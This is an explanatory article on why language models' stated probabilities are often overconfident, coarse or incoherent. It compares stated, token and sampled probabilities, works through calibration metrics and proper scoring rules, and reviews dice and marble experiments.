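# Why language models' stated probabilities are unreliable, and what changes when they give a distribution over options

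## Stated probabilities, and how they are read and scored

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large amount of writing. When someone asks how likely an event is, the model will usually write a number, such as "70%", which researchers call a verbalised or stated probability. Software increasingly acts on these numbers. For example, a program may flag a claim or hand a case to a person when the number crosses a threshold. But the number is often too high, tends to be one of a few round values, and can conflict with the number the same model writes when asked how likely the event is not to happen. How serious these faults are depends a good deal on the model, when it was released, and how the question is asked.

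Suppose a user wants to know how likely a Democrat is to win the 2028 US presidential election. The user can ask for a single number. In one exchange that *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) documents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running with low reasoning effort, gave 50%. The user can also ask about each outcome in its own call, so that neither answer is in the model's context when it gives the other. This is called separate elicitation. In a separate chat, the same model gave a 55% probability that the winner would not be a Democrat. The two outcomes form a partition, meaning that exactly one must occur, so their probabilities should total 100%, but these total 105%. Finally, the user can ask about both outcomes in one request and require the probabilities to total 100%, which produces a listed distribution. A reply of 48% and 52% would meet that requirement, as would one of 5% and 95%.

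### Three readings of one model

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step its output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

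Three different quantities from this process are called probabilities. Suppose the model must answer the election question with "Yes" or "No". The token probability is what the output layer assigns to "Yes" before the model writes anything, say 0.82. The sampled frequency is the share of repeated runs that produce "Yes", say 79 in 100. The verbalised probability is the number the model writes when the prompt asks for one, say "60%". The model generates that "60%" like any other text. The output layer also gave some probability to a "5" or a "7" in place of the "6", and nothing in the mechanism forces the written number to match the other two quantities.

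If the answer is one token and the temperature is 1, an answer's sampled frequency approaches its token probability with more runs. This no longer holds when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because different runs can reason towards different answers.

The difference between the readings can be as small as a change of prompt. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) obtains a stated number with the instruction "Provide the probability that your guess is correct." For the token reading, it prompts the model to judge whether the answer is true or false, and calculates confidence as P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)) at the first position of the reply. This division, called normalisation, discards any probability given to other words.

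Probabilities read from a model's tokens can differ widely from the ones it states. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but over 480 pairs their sum was off by an average of 0.293 when read from tokens and 0.122 when stated by the model. The token reading also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The answers' average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

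### Access and cost

Any chatbot can state a probability in its text, but token probabilities are available only if the provider exposes them. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, as of November 2026, programmers can request the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering). In 2025, Microsoft listed the feature as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on Microsoft's own cloud service. Users in the 2026 forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got token probabilities from some GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off, but also encountered several server errors.

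Other providers offer less access to token probabilities. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which describes how to call Claude models with OpenAI's software, the service ignores requests for log probabilities and leaves the field empty. According to a user report, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, these Google models don't return log probabilities either, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Much of the research on token probabilities therefore uses open-weight models, which researchers can run themselves.

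Sampling can be used almost everywhere, but it costs several times as much as asking for a single answer. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) compared the cost of each method on Qwen3-32B with the cost of an answer without a confidence estimate. Reading the token probability added no cost, asking for a stated number cost 1.7 times as much, sampling four answers cost 4.0 times as much, and averaging four stated numbers cost 6.8 times as much.

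A frequency estimated from four samples is also very coarse, since it can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the long-run frequency is 70%, an estimate from four samples has a standard error of about 23 percentage points, compared with about 5 for 100 samples. Stated probabilities are coarse too. On one set of film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%.

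Merdjanovska and her co-authors recovered some of the lost detail by weighting each possible digit by its token probability. If the tens digit is "9" with probability 0.7 and "8" with probability 0.3, and the units digit is certainly "5", the reading becomes 92 instead of 95 or 85. This method gave at least 630 distinct values on every dataset and took no more computation than an ordinary stated number, but it needs access to token probabilities, which many providers withhold.

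### Where the readings came from

The term "verbalized probability" comes from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They objected that token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording. A model may give a low probability to each paraphrase of a well-supported claim because the claim can be worded in many ways. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 10,000 questions involving addition or subtraction, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence equal to its accuracy on that type of question. They then tested whether the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy on other kinds of arithmetic.

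The results were mixed. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below some number, the stated numbers had a mean squared error of 0.220, against 0.374 for the token probability of the answer (lower is better). On multiplication and division the stated numbers did worse, at 0.155 against 0.104, and giving the same probability for every question did about as well as they did. GPT-3 had also been trained to state these confidences. Without that training it was visibly miscalibrated until the prompt contained 25 or more worked examples, and most people who ask a model for a probability today supply none. The idea still spread quickly, and *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found 53 relevant papers from 2022 onwards.

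In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) used token probabilities to measure how models evaluate their own answers. They gave Anthropic's models, of up to 52 billion parameters, a question, an answer the model had produced earlier, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigned to (A). With no examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%, but twenty examples improved it considerably. Showing the model several of its own alternative answers first also helped, mostly on questions with short answers.

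The same researchers trained an additional output, P(IK), for "I know", to predict whether the model would get a question right before it had proposed any answer. The correct value for each question was the share of 30 sampled answers that were right. They also looked briefly at a model that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Its token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. According to Kim and Kang, later comparisons have differed on whether stated or token confidence is better, with stated confidence ahead in an influential one from 2023.

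### Calibration, coherence and discrimination

Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so 70% of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely do happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Coherence means that a set of probabilities follows the rules of probability, whether or not the probabilities are accurate. A forecaster can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose three forecasters each answer two separate questions every morning for ten days, and it rains on five of those days.

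| Forecaster | "Rain?" on the wet days | "Rain?" on the dry days | "No rain?" on every day | Has only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% | 50% | 70% | calibration |
| Ben | 90% | 90% | 10% | coherence |
| Cleo | 20% | 10% | 60% | discrimination |

Ann's forecasts of rain are perfectly calibrated, since it rains on half the days, but they do not distinguish wet days from dry ones. Her two answers also total 120%, which anyone who checked only the rain question would miss. Ben's answers always total 100%, but his forecasts of rain are far too high. Cleo ranks the days perfectly, giving every wet day a higher chance of rain than any dry day, but her numbers are much too low on the wet days and her answers never total 100%.

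Ben's problem also occurs in real systems. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, wrote questions whose exact answers follow from counts given in the prompt. In a case they chose as an illustration, the event had a probability of 220/317, or about 0.694. Jev, a commercial service that returns probabilities instead of text, gave 0.84 when asked about the event alone and 0.97 when asked for a distribution over the event and its opposite. The probabilities in the second reply sum to 1 by construction, but 0.97 is further from the correct answer. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for referring the case to someone else. A program should then answer only when its confidence is at least 90%, so it would refer the case at 0.84 but answer at 0.97, with a 31% chance of being wrong.

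### Scoring ten quiz answers

Suppose a model answers ten quiz questions and states its confidence in each answer.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 1 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 2 | 2 | 50% | 20 points |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups the answers by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

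ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

For the quiz, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.14. The result depends on how the answers are grouped. Kim and Kang use ten groups of equal width, which still gives 0.14 for the quiz. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of answers, which would put each quiz answer in its own group and raise the ECE to 0.42. Ten answers is an extreme case, however. With roughly 700 to 1,200 answers in each test, Kim and Kang found that changing the estimation method shifted their comparison by at most 0.027.

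The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the total, and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 70%, each right answer adds 0.09 and each wrong one adds 0.49. The two answers at 50% add 0.25 each. Dividing the total of 2.50 by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.25, the same as if the model had stated 50% every time.

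AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 15/24, or 0.625, where chance is 0.5. Only the order of the confidences counts, so halving them all would leave the AUROC unchanged. A change in AUROC therefore means that the answers' ranking has changed. When Kim and Kang altered the text before the answer, the average AUROC of the token reading rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of the stated numbers stayed at 0.702.

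### Why honest numbers should score best

A score is also an incentive, for a forecaster and for a model in training. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score passes this test. If an answer has probability q of being right and the forecaster writes p, the expected score is

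q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the squared term is zero only when p equals q. If q is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%. Using the unsquared distance between p and y as the penalty would reward exaggeration, because the average would then be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for 100%.

ECE is not proper either. If a model gave 60% for each of ten quiz answers and six were right, its ECE would be zero, but its numbers would be useless for picking out the wrong answers. In tests by Merdjanovska and her co-authors, confidences generated at random had an average ECE of 0.223 over four datasets, slightly better than the 0.235 of Qwen3-32B's stated confidences. The stated confidences had a much better AUROC, at 0.661 compared with 0.482 for the random ones. A low ECE on its own is therefore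 weak evidence that a model's confidence is informative.

The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It is also strictly proper but much harsher, with an infinite penalty when something happens that the forecaster had put at zero. In 20 of the 990 valid full distributions that Chen and Li scored, Jev gave zero to outcomes that were possible. The Brier score stays finite in such cases. For a listed distribution, it is the sum of the squared differences over all the outcomes. On a yes/no question this sum is twice the single-number score, so figures from the two versions are not comparable. Where the exact odds are known, as with the roll of a fair die, the expected score can be calculated without waiting for an outcome.

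## Stated odds for die rolls

When a question specifies a fair six-sided die, the right probability for each face is exactly 1/6, because nothing in the description sets one face apart from the others. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a casino game with an eight-sided and a twenty-sided die, and notes that it depends on assuming that the device is fair. A real device, unlike an ideal die, may allow better predictions. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a machine that helped them predict roulette in casinos.

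Dice are useful for testing stated probabilities because the correct probabilities are known. A researcher can check the accuracy of a single answer by comparing it with 1/6, and can check coherence separately by adding up the answers for all six faces. After an election, a researcher knows who won but not whether 60% was the right forecast, and can only judge many forecasts together.

### The cost of a wrong confidence

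Suppose a model predicts that the die will land on 4 and states a confidence of c. The prediction comes true one time in six, so its expected Brier score is

(1/6)(1 − c)² + (5/6)c² = (c − 1/6)² + 5/36

The last term, about 0.139, is the part that no forecaster can avoid, and the squared term is the model's own error.

| Stated confidence in "4" | Score if it lands on 4 | Score if it doesn't | Expected score | Model's own error |
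|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.028 |
| 1/6 | 0.694 | 0.028 | 0.139 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.111 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.538 |

In the experiments of *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat answered "4" every time a prompt told them to roll a die. A confidence of 90% might make sense if it measured how strongly a model favoured "4" over other replies, but that preference is unrelated to where a real die lands.

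Stating a confidence of 20% instead of 1/6 adds only 0.001 to the expected score. If the model were scored on real rolls, it would take about 2,000 of them for the difference in score to reach two standard errors. Comparing the stated 20% directly with 1/6 shows the error without any rolls.

### Six answers or one list

Suppose a user asks about each face in a separate call and gets 20% six times. The answers total 120%, so they are incoherent, though each is only about 3 points too high. A listed distribution would total 100% but could still be much less accurate than these answers. The table shows the total expected Brier score for all six faces. The best possible total is six times 5/36, or 0.833.

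| Probabilities for the six faces | Total | Expected score over all faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 for each | 100% | 0.833 |
| 20% for each | 120% | 0.840 |
| 50% for "4", 10% for each of the others | 100% | 0.967 |
| 100% for "4" | 100% | 1.667 |

The incoherent set is second best. Normalising it, by dividing each answer by the total of 120%, turns each 20% into 16.7%, which makes the set coherent and accurate. This works because all six answers are too high by the same proportion. The third set is worse, and normalising can't improve it because its total is already 100%. So whether normalisation helps a real model depends on the kind of errors it makes.

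### 1,728 questions about dice

In May 2025, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths tested this on Gemma-2-9b-instruct, a small open-weight model from Google, in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*. They wrote 1,728 questions about dice with between 3 and 17 sides, rolled up to five times. They paired each question with one about the complementary event. For example, they paired a question about the probability of rolling a 5 on a six-sided die with one about the probability of rolling any other number. Many questions were about sums, such as whether several rolls would total more than some number.

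They also wrote 480 questions, again with partners, about combinations of dice that were missing from the first set: six rolls of a six-sided die, four of a ten-sided die, three of a twelve-sided die and two of a sixteen-sided die. They called the two sets training and test sets, but they used the training set only to train methods that read the model's internal state, described below, and did not train Gemma on either set.

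The prompt limited Gemma to an intuitive judgment, given as a number between 0 and 1, so it could not work out the answer in writing. This made some questions difficult, because six rolls of a six-sided die have 46,656 equally likely outcomes, and the exact answer requires counting those in which the event occurs.

For each pair, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths measured incoherence as the distance between the pair's total and 1:

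Incoherence = |P(A) + P(not A) − 1|

They measured accuracy in two ways, by correlation with the true probabilities and by mean squared error. The squared error here is the distance from the exact probability and not from the outcome of a roll, so a perfect model would score zero. These are the results for the 480 new questions and their partners:

| Source of the probabilities (Gemma-2-9b) | Mean incoherence | Correlation with truth | Mean squared error |
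|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, asked separately | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| The same, divided by each pair's total | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Stated together, with reasoning | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | −0.13 | 0.465 |

On the first set of questions, the separate answers had a mean incoherence of 0.130, a correlation of 0.80 and a squared error of 0.060. The sum of the two answers in a pair differed from 100% by 13 to 14 percentage points on average, much as two of the three researchers had found in earlier work. The correlations are fairly high, but they show only that higher stated probabilities tended to go with higher true ones. On the new dice, the squared error was 0.093, so a typical error was around 30 percentage points (the square root of 0.093 is about 0.30).

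Dividing each answer by its pair's total removed almost all the incoherence. The remaining 0.002 is what one pair in 480 would produce if Gemma had given zero to both events, because dividing by a total of zero is impossible. Accuracy did not improve, and squared error rose slightly, from 0.060 to 0.065 on the first set and from 0.093 to 0.101 on the second. Only the first increase was statistically significant at the 5% level.

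Dividing two stated probabilities by their total can increase the error, because a total other than 100% means that something is wrong but doesn't identify which answer to correct. Suppose a model gives 5% for rolling a 5 or a 6, whose true probability is 1/3, and 60% for the complement, whose true probability is 2/3. The first answer is far too low and the second is nearly right. Dividing both by their total of 65% gives 8% and 92%. The first answer barely improves, the second becomes much too high, and the mean squared error rises from 0.042 to 0.066.

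### Asking for both answers at once

In a further experiment on the 480 new questions, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths put each question and its partner in the same prompt and let Gemma reason in writing before giving the two probabilities. Incoherence fell to about zero, and the squared error fell from 0.093 to 0.07, a statistically significant improvement.

The experiment doesn't show whether the paired format caused this, because it made two changes at once, showing Gemma both events and letting it reason. Separating the effects would have required also testing separate questions with reasoning and paired questions without it.

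The model can become more coherent without reasoning about dice, because once the first answer is in the context, it only has to subtract that answer from 1 to get the second. But if the first answer is 30 points too high, the second will then be 30 points too low. The gain in accuracy more plausibly came from the reasoning, which let Gemma count outcomes. The normalised answers support this, since they were almost perfectly coherent but no more accurate than before. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model that has to divide 100% between two events may weigh them against each other, which is different from dividing two finished answers by their total.

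The experiment shows that Gemma could do better than its intuitive answers to separate questions. Even with the better procedure, its typical error was about 26 percentage points, so its coherent answers were still poor estimates.

### Looking for better probabilities inside the model

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths mainly wanted to find out whether Gemma's internal state contained more coherent probabilities than the ones it wrote. For each question, they took the embedding of the last token, which is the list of numbers the model computes for that token, from just before the output layer.

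They then trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which the first compresses each embedding to ten numbers and the second rebuilds the embedding from those ten. They added one more task. The procedure flips the sign of the first number, z, keeps the other nine, and must then produce the embedding of the complementary question. To do both tasks well, z has to capture the difference between "a 5" and "a number other than 5". The researchers treated z as the logarithm of the odds and converted it to a probability:

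P = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

The training used neither the true probabilities nor the ones Gemma had stated. Flipping the sign of z turns P into 1 − P, but each question has its own embedding, so the two values of z from a real pair need not be exact opposites, which is why some incoherence remained.

On the new dice, the recovered probabilities had a mean incoherence of 0.038, compared with 0.137 for the stated ones. Incoherence was 0.346 when the researchers removed the sign-flipping task, so the improvement depended on that task. But the recovered probabilities were no more accurate than the stated ones, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.90.

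Zhu, Yan and Griffiths suggest that important information may be lost when a model writes its probabilities as text. Their results on new dice give this only limited support. Dividing the stated answers by their total, which requires no access to the embeddings, made them about as coherent as the probabilities recovered from the embeddings, and neither method brought the answers closer to the truth. The best evidence comes from the first set of questions, where probabilities recovered from a slightly earlier layer had a correlation of 0.89 with the truth, compared with 0.80 for the stated ones. They did not report this comparison for the new dice. At still earlier layers the correlation was negative, perhaps because nothing in the training determines whether a positive z means "likely" or "unlikely".

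A simpler method, a linear probe, did much worse. It predicted the log odds of each probability from a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding, and the researchers chose the weights using the true probabilities of the first set. The probe was almost perfect on those questions but failed on the new dice, with a squared error of 0.465. Answering 50% every time would have given an error of at most 0.25. Gemma-2-9b's embeddings contain 3,584 numbers, and the first set had only 3,456 questions including the partners, so the probe had enough weights to fit every answer without learning anything general about dice. A second version that predicted the probabilities directly also failed on the new dice and could give values below 0 or above 1.

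The researchers repeated the main experiment on Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a similarly small open-weight model from Meta, using the first set of questions. Its stated answers were worse than Gemma's, with a mean incoherence of 0.24, a correlation of 0.67 and a squared error of 0.097. Recovering probabilities from its embeddings reduced the incoherence to 0.07 but did not improve accuracy, with a squared error of 0.113. In both models, the method made the probabilities more coherent but not more accurate.

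### Known odds and the models of 2026

These two models were small, and in the main test they had to answer without reasoning. In June 2026, Avena, Bet and Busoni tested eight much stronger commercial models in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*. They ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave 16 configurations. On 50 textbook exercises in elementary probability, average accuracy was 96%, and nine of the configurations scored above 99%. So current models can usually work out the odds of an ordinary die.

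But a model may answer an easy question correctly without calculating anything, since "one in six" appears often enough in writing about dice for it to repeat. Avena and colleagues also set 20 exercises with counterintuitive answers. Average accuracy was 59%, and the best configuration, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84%. When the researchers disguised well-known puzzles while keeping the same mathematics, performance fell by more than 20% on average. The effect of disguise may be larger than this, since some of the stronger models identified the original puzzle anyway.

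One of their puzzles changes the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a player picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens an empty door from the other two. The prize is behind the remaining door with probability 2/3, so the player should switch. In the altered version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, and the player wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host opens one of the other two doors to show a sheep, and it is the wrong one. This is certain to happen if the player picked the right sheep, has probability 1/2 if the player picked the car, and is impossible if the player picked the wrong sheep. The player's door therefore hides the right sheep with probability 2/3, so the player should stay. Several models gave the original problem's answer, which is to switch.

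Numbers in the prompt can similarly make the task easy. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4.1-mini, the count of every possible outcome and asked for the whole distribution. The errors were close to zero. Conditional probabilities were harder because the models first had to pick out the relevant counts. The models also lost count when they had to tally a long list of observations themselves.

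Dice can be an even weaker test if the model was trained on similar questions. *Bongard* (2026) describes a model built to return probabilities for listed options. Its training data included questions about known random mechanisms, with their exact probabilities. A good score on dice may show that this training worked for dice, but it is weaker evidence about the model's other estimates.

Other recent tests ask for a full distribution and include less familiar cases. *Intern-Decision* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes 96 questions with exact answers, written in October 2026. The die question lists eight options, numbered 1 to 8, for a six-sided die. The correct answer gives 1/6 to each number from 1 to 6 and zero to 7 and 8. A system that puts all its probability on one real face fails the test, even though that face is a possible result.

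They compared Jev with their own 4-billion-parameter model, which normalises the token probabilities of the listed options so that its probabilities always total 100%, as Jev's do. On the 16 questions about simple chance, which included the die, coloured sweets and lottery tickets, the expected Brier score was 0.490 for Jev 1.13.0 and 0.483 for their model. Flattening their model's probabilities with a temperature of about 2, fitted on other data, improved its score to 0.421, so the original probabilities were generally too extreme.

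The adjustment made their model less accurate on the standard Monty Hall problem, where the right answer for the remaining door is 67%. The model gave 65% before the change and 58% after it, while Jev gave 82%. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in their own controlled experiments, where Jev could often identify the most likely outcome but substantially overstated its probability.

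The format of the question also affects accuracy. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev in September 2026 on 365 questions built from 92 problems with known probabilities. Jev's answers were off by an average of 8 percentage points in its yes/no format and 24 points when it divided the probability between the options "True" and "False". The two probabilities sum to 1 in both formats, so coherence can't explain the difference.

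Porcedda proposes that the second format drops a hidden third answer, "uncertain", and rescales the other two. For example, if the hidden probabilities were 40% true, 23% false and 37% uncertain, dropping "uncertain" would raise "True" to 63%. A correction based on this idea halved the average error to 12 points, but Porcedda fitted and tested it on the same problems. A simpler possible explanation is that the question was about the "truth status" of an event, and this wording might lead a system to pick the likelier status instead of reporting the odds.

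### The odds of a die and the odds of being right

A single die cannot test discrimination because every face has the same probability. A perfect forecaster gives the same number to every face and gets an AUROC of 0.5, the same as a model that gives 50% to everything. A mixed set of questions, such as Zhu, Yan and Griffiths used, partly avoids this problem because the true odds vary from question to question.

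A model that states the right odds may also fail to use them. *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game* describes a test with a fair 1,024-sided die, in which models had to answer without reasoning. There are 172 primes up to 1,024, so the chance of rolling one is about 17%. All the models came close when asked for this number. They also had to choose between two bets, one that paid 50 on a prime and one that paid a varying amount on any other number. A player who knows the odds should switch to the first bet once the second pays less than about 10. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, almost never switched until the second bet paid so little that the two bets would be equally good only if the chance of a prime were around 0.01%. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2 instead bet as if primes were more common than they are.

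The most important limit of the die example is that a die's odds are a fact about the die, whereas a model's 70% confidence in a quiz answer is an estimate of its own reliability. The answer is already right or wrong, and the model cannot derive the 70% from symmetry, as it could with a die's odds. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested this kind of estimate on ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model chose 100 mathematical conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving and stated a probability for each. For the 87 that remained after unsuitable problems were removed, the probabilities were useful for ranking the conjectures but badly wrong as literal chances of success.

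## Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Asking a model for the odds of a die roll is a different task from telling it to roll the die. The correct odds are 1/6 for each face. When the model is told to roll, any face from 1 to 6 is a valid reply, so a fault appears only over many runs, when one face comes up far too often. The target is therefore how often the model gives each face, whereas in a quiz one answer is true and the model should give it every time.

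GPT-4.1 can state the odds for a fair die but cannot imitate its rolls. When Toney-Wails and Wails tested it in *Certain but not Probable?*, it answered "4" to every request for a roll. It gave the correct odds when they asked about their prompts in follow-up chats.

### Ten chance scenarios

Toney-Wails and Wails gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as flipping a coin, spinning a roulette wheel and picking a Shakespeare play, and told the models to reply with only the result. They ran each prompt five times as it stood and five times with wording that made the odds explicit, such as a "fair" die or a play picked "uniformly at random". For each answer they recorded the token probability and the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

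H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, and a die that always lands on 4 has an entropy of zero. These are some of the results for GPT-4.1:

| Prompt | Correct probability | Token probability, plain prompt | Token probability, explicit odds | Correct entropy | Entropy, plain prompt | Entropy, explicit odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |
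| Die roll | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 | 2.58 | 0.279 | 0.447 |
| Roulette | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 5.25 | 3.39 | 3.34 |
| Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66 | 0.2 | 5.29 | 0.89 | 2.98 |

Calling the die "fair" barely helped. Stating the odds explicitly made a large difference for the Shakespeare plays but almost none for roulette. GPT-4.1's token probability was furthest from the correct one for the coin and the die, whose odds are the easiest to state.

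DeepSeek-Chat also answered "4" on every roll, but its average token probability on the plain prompt was only 0.3. At that probability, five 4s in a row would occur less than 1% of the time, so 0.3 may not be the model's actual chance of answering "4".

### Why the draws don't follow the stated odds

In the text a model first learns from, the number after "I rolled a die and got" is whatever people chose to write, and those choices need not be uniform. Later training rewards the model for good replies, usually judged one at a time, so someone grading a reply of "4" can't tell whether the previous hundred replies were also "4". Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, point out that such rewards make it optimal to repeat a single best answer.

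They told models to draw from five simple distributions and measured how far the frequencies in 200 replies were from the target, using the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two distributions don't overlap. A model that always rolled a 4 would be 0.83 away from a fair die. For OLMo-2, an open model with a version available from each stage of training, the average distance was 0.236 after the initial training on text. It rose to 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after training on preferences between replies, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The later training made an existing fault worse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that outputs can also be too varied rather than collapsing onto a few options, depending on the model and the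 dataset.

Raising the temperature is not enough to fix a severe collapse. On some of the targets that Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the logits of the two likeliest tokens differed by more than 14. At temperature T, a difference of 14 makes one token exp(14/T) times as likely as the other. A 70/30 split needs a ratio of 7/3, so T would have to be 14 / ln(7/3), or about 16.5, but the service allows at most 2.

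A language model can correctly state that each face of a fair die has probability 1/6 and still produce some faces too often when asked to simulate rolls. A model that simulated the rolls perfectly could still overstate the odds when asked for them, so correcting one fault does not necessarily correct the other.

### Marbles, word order and wording

The instruction to "roll a die" leaves the odds partly implicit. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) instead uses prompts that include the relevant numbers. In one example, someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model must complete the sentence with the marble's colour. The token probability of "red" should be about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

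They tested twelve models on 165,000 marble problems with different numbers, colours and orders. When a model puts all its probability on the two colours, their error measure is √2 times the gap between its probability and the right one, so GPT-4o's average of 0.40 corresponds to an error of about 28 percentage points. Always giving 100% to the more common colour would be off by 33 points, and always giving it 70% would be off by 11. All twelve models did worse than the 70% rule and worse than randomly generated probabilities.

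The errors also depended on details that should not matter, such as the order in which the prompt listed the colours. When purple came before white, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 test cases, regardless of how many marbles of each colour there were. When white came first, it nearly always favoured whichever colour had more marbles.

Eight of the models were available both before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Before tuning, they gave only 30% to 54% of their probability to the two colours and the rest to other words. Tuning raised the colours' share in every case, but it also put too much of the probability on one colour.

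Kensho, the company behind the study, published an update in 2025, *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration*. It covers newer models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, with 10,000 new examples for each. GPT-5.2 always favoured the more common colour, and GPT-4.1-mini almost always favoured the colour listed first. None of the newer models was well calibrated, and GPT-4o still had the lowest average error.

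Whether GPT-5.2's behaviour is a fault depends on the purpose. If a bag is 60% red, always guessing red is right 60% of the time, while guessing red 60% of the time and the other colour 40% is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). GPT-5.2's approach therefore suits someone who wants the best guess, but not someone simulating many draws from the bag. Favouring the first colour regardless of the numbers is wrong for both purposes.

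### Correct answers and wrong completions

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) partly avoid this ambiguity in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*. In the version published in February 2026, they gave ten open-weight models the same scenarios both as multiple-choice questions about a probability and as texts that stopped just before the outcome. For the texts, they read the token probability of each possible ending. One of their tests was whether the most likely outcome got the highest token probability. A model that always guesses the most likely outcome would pass this test.

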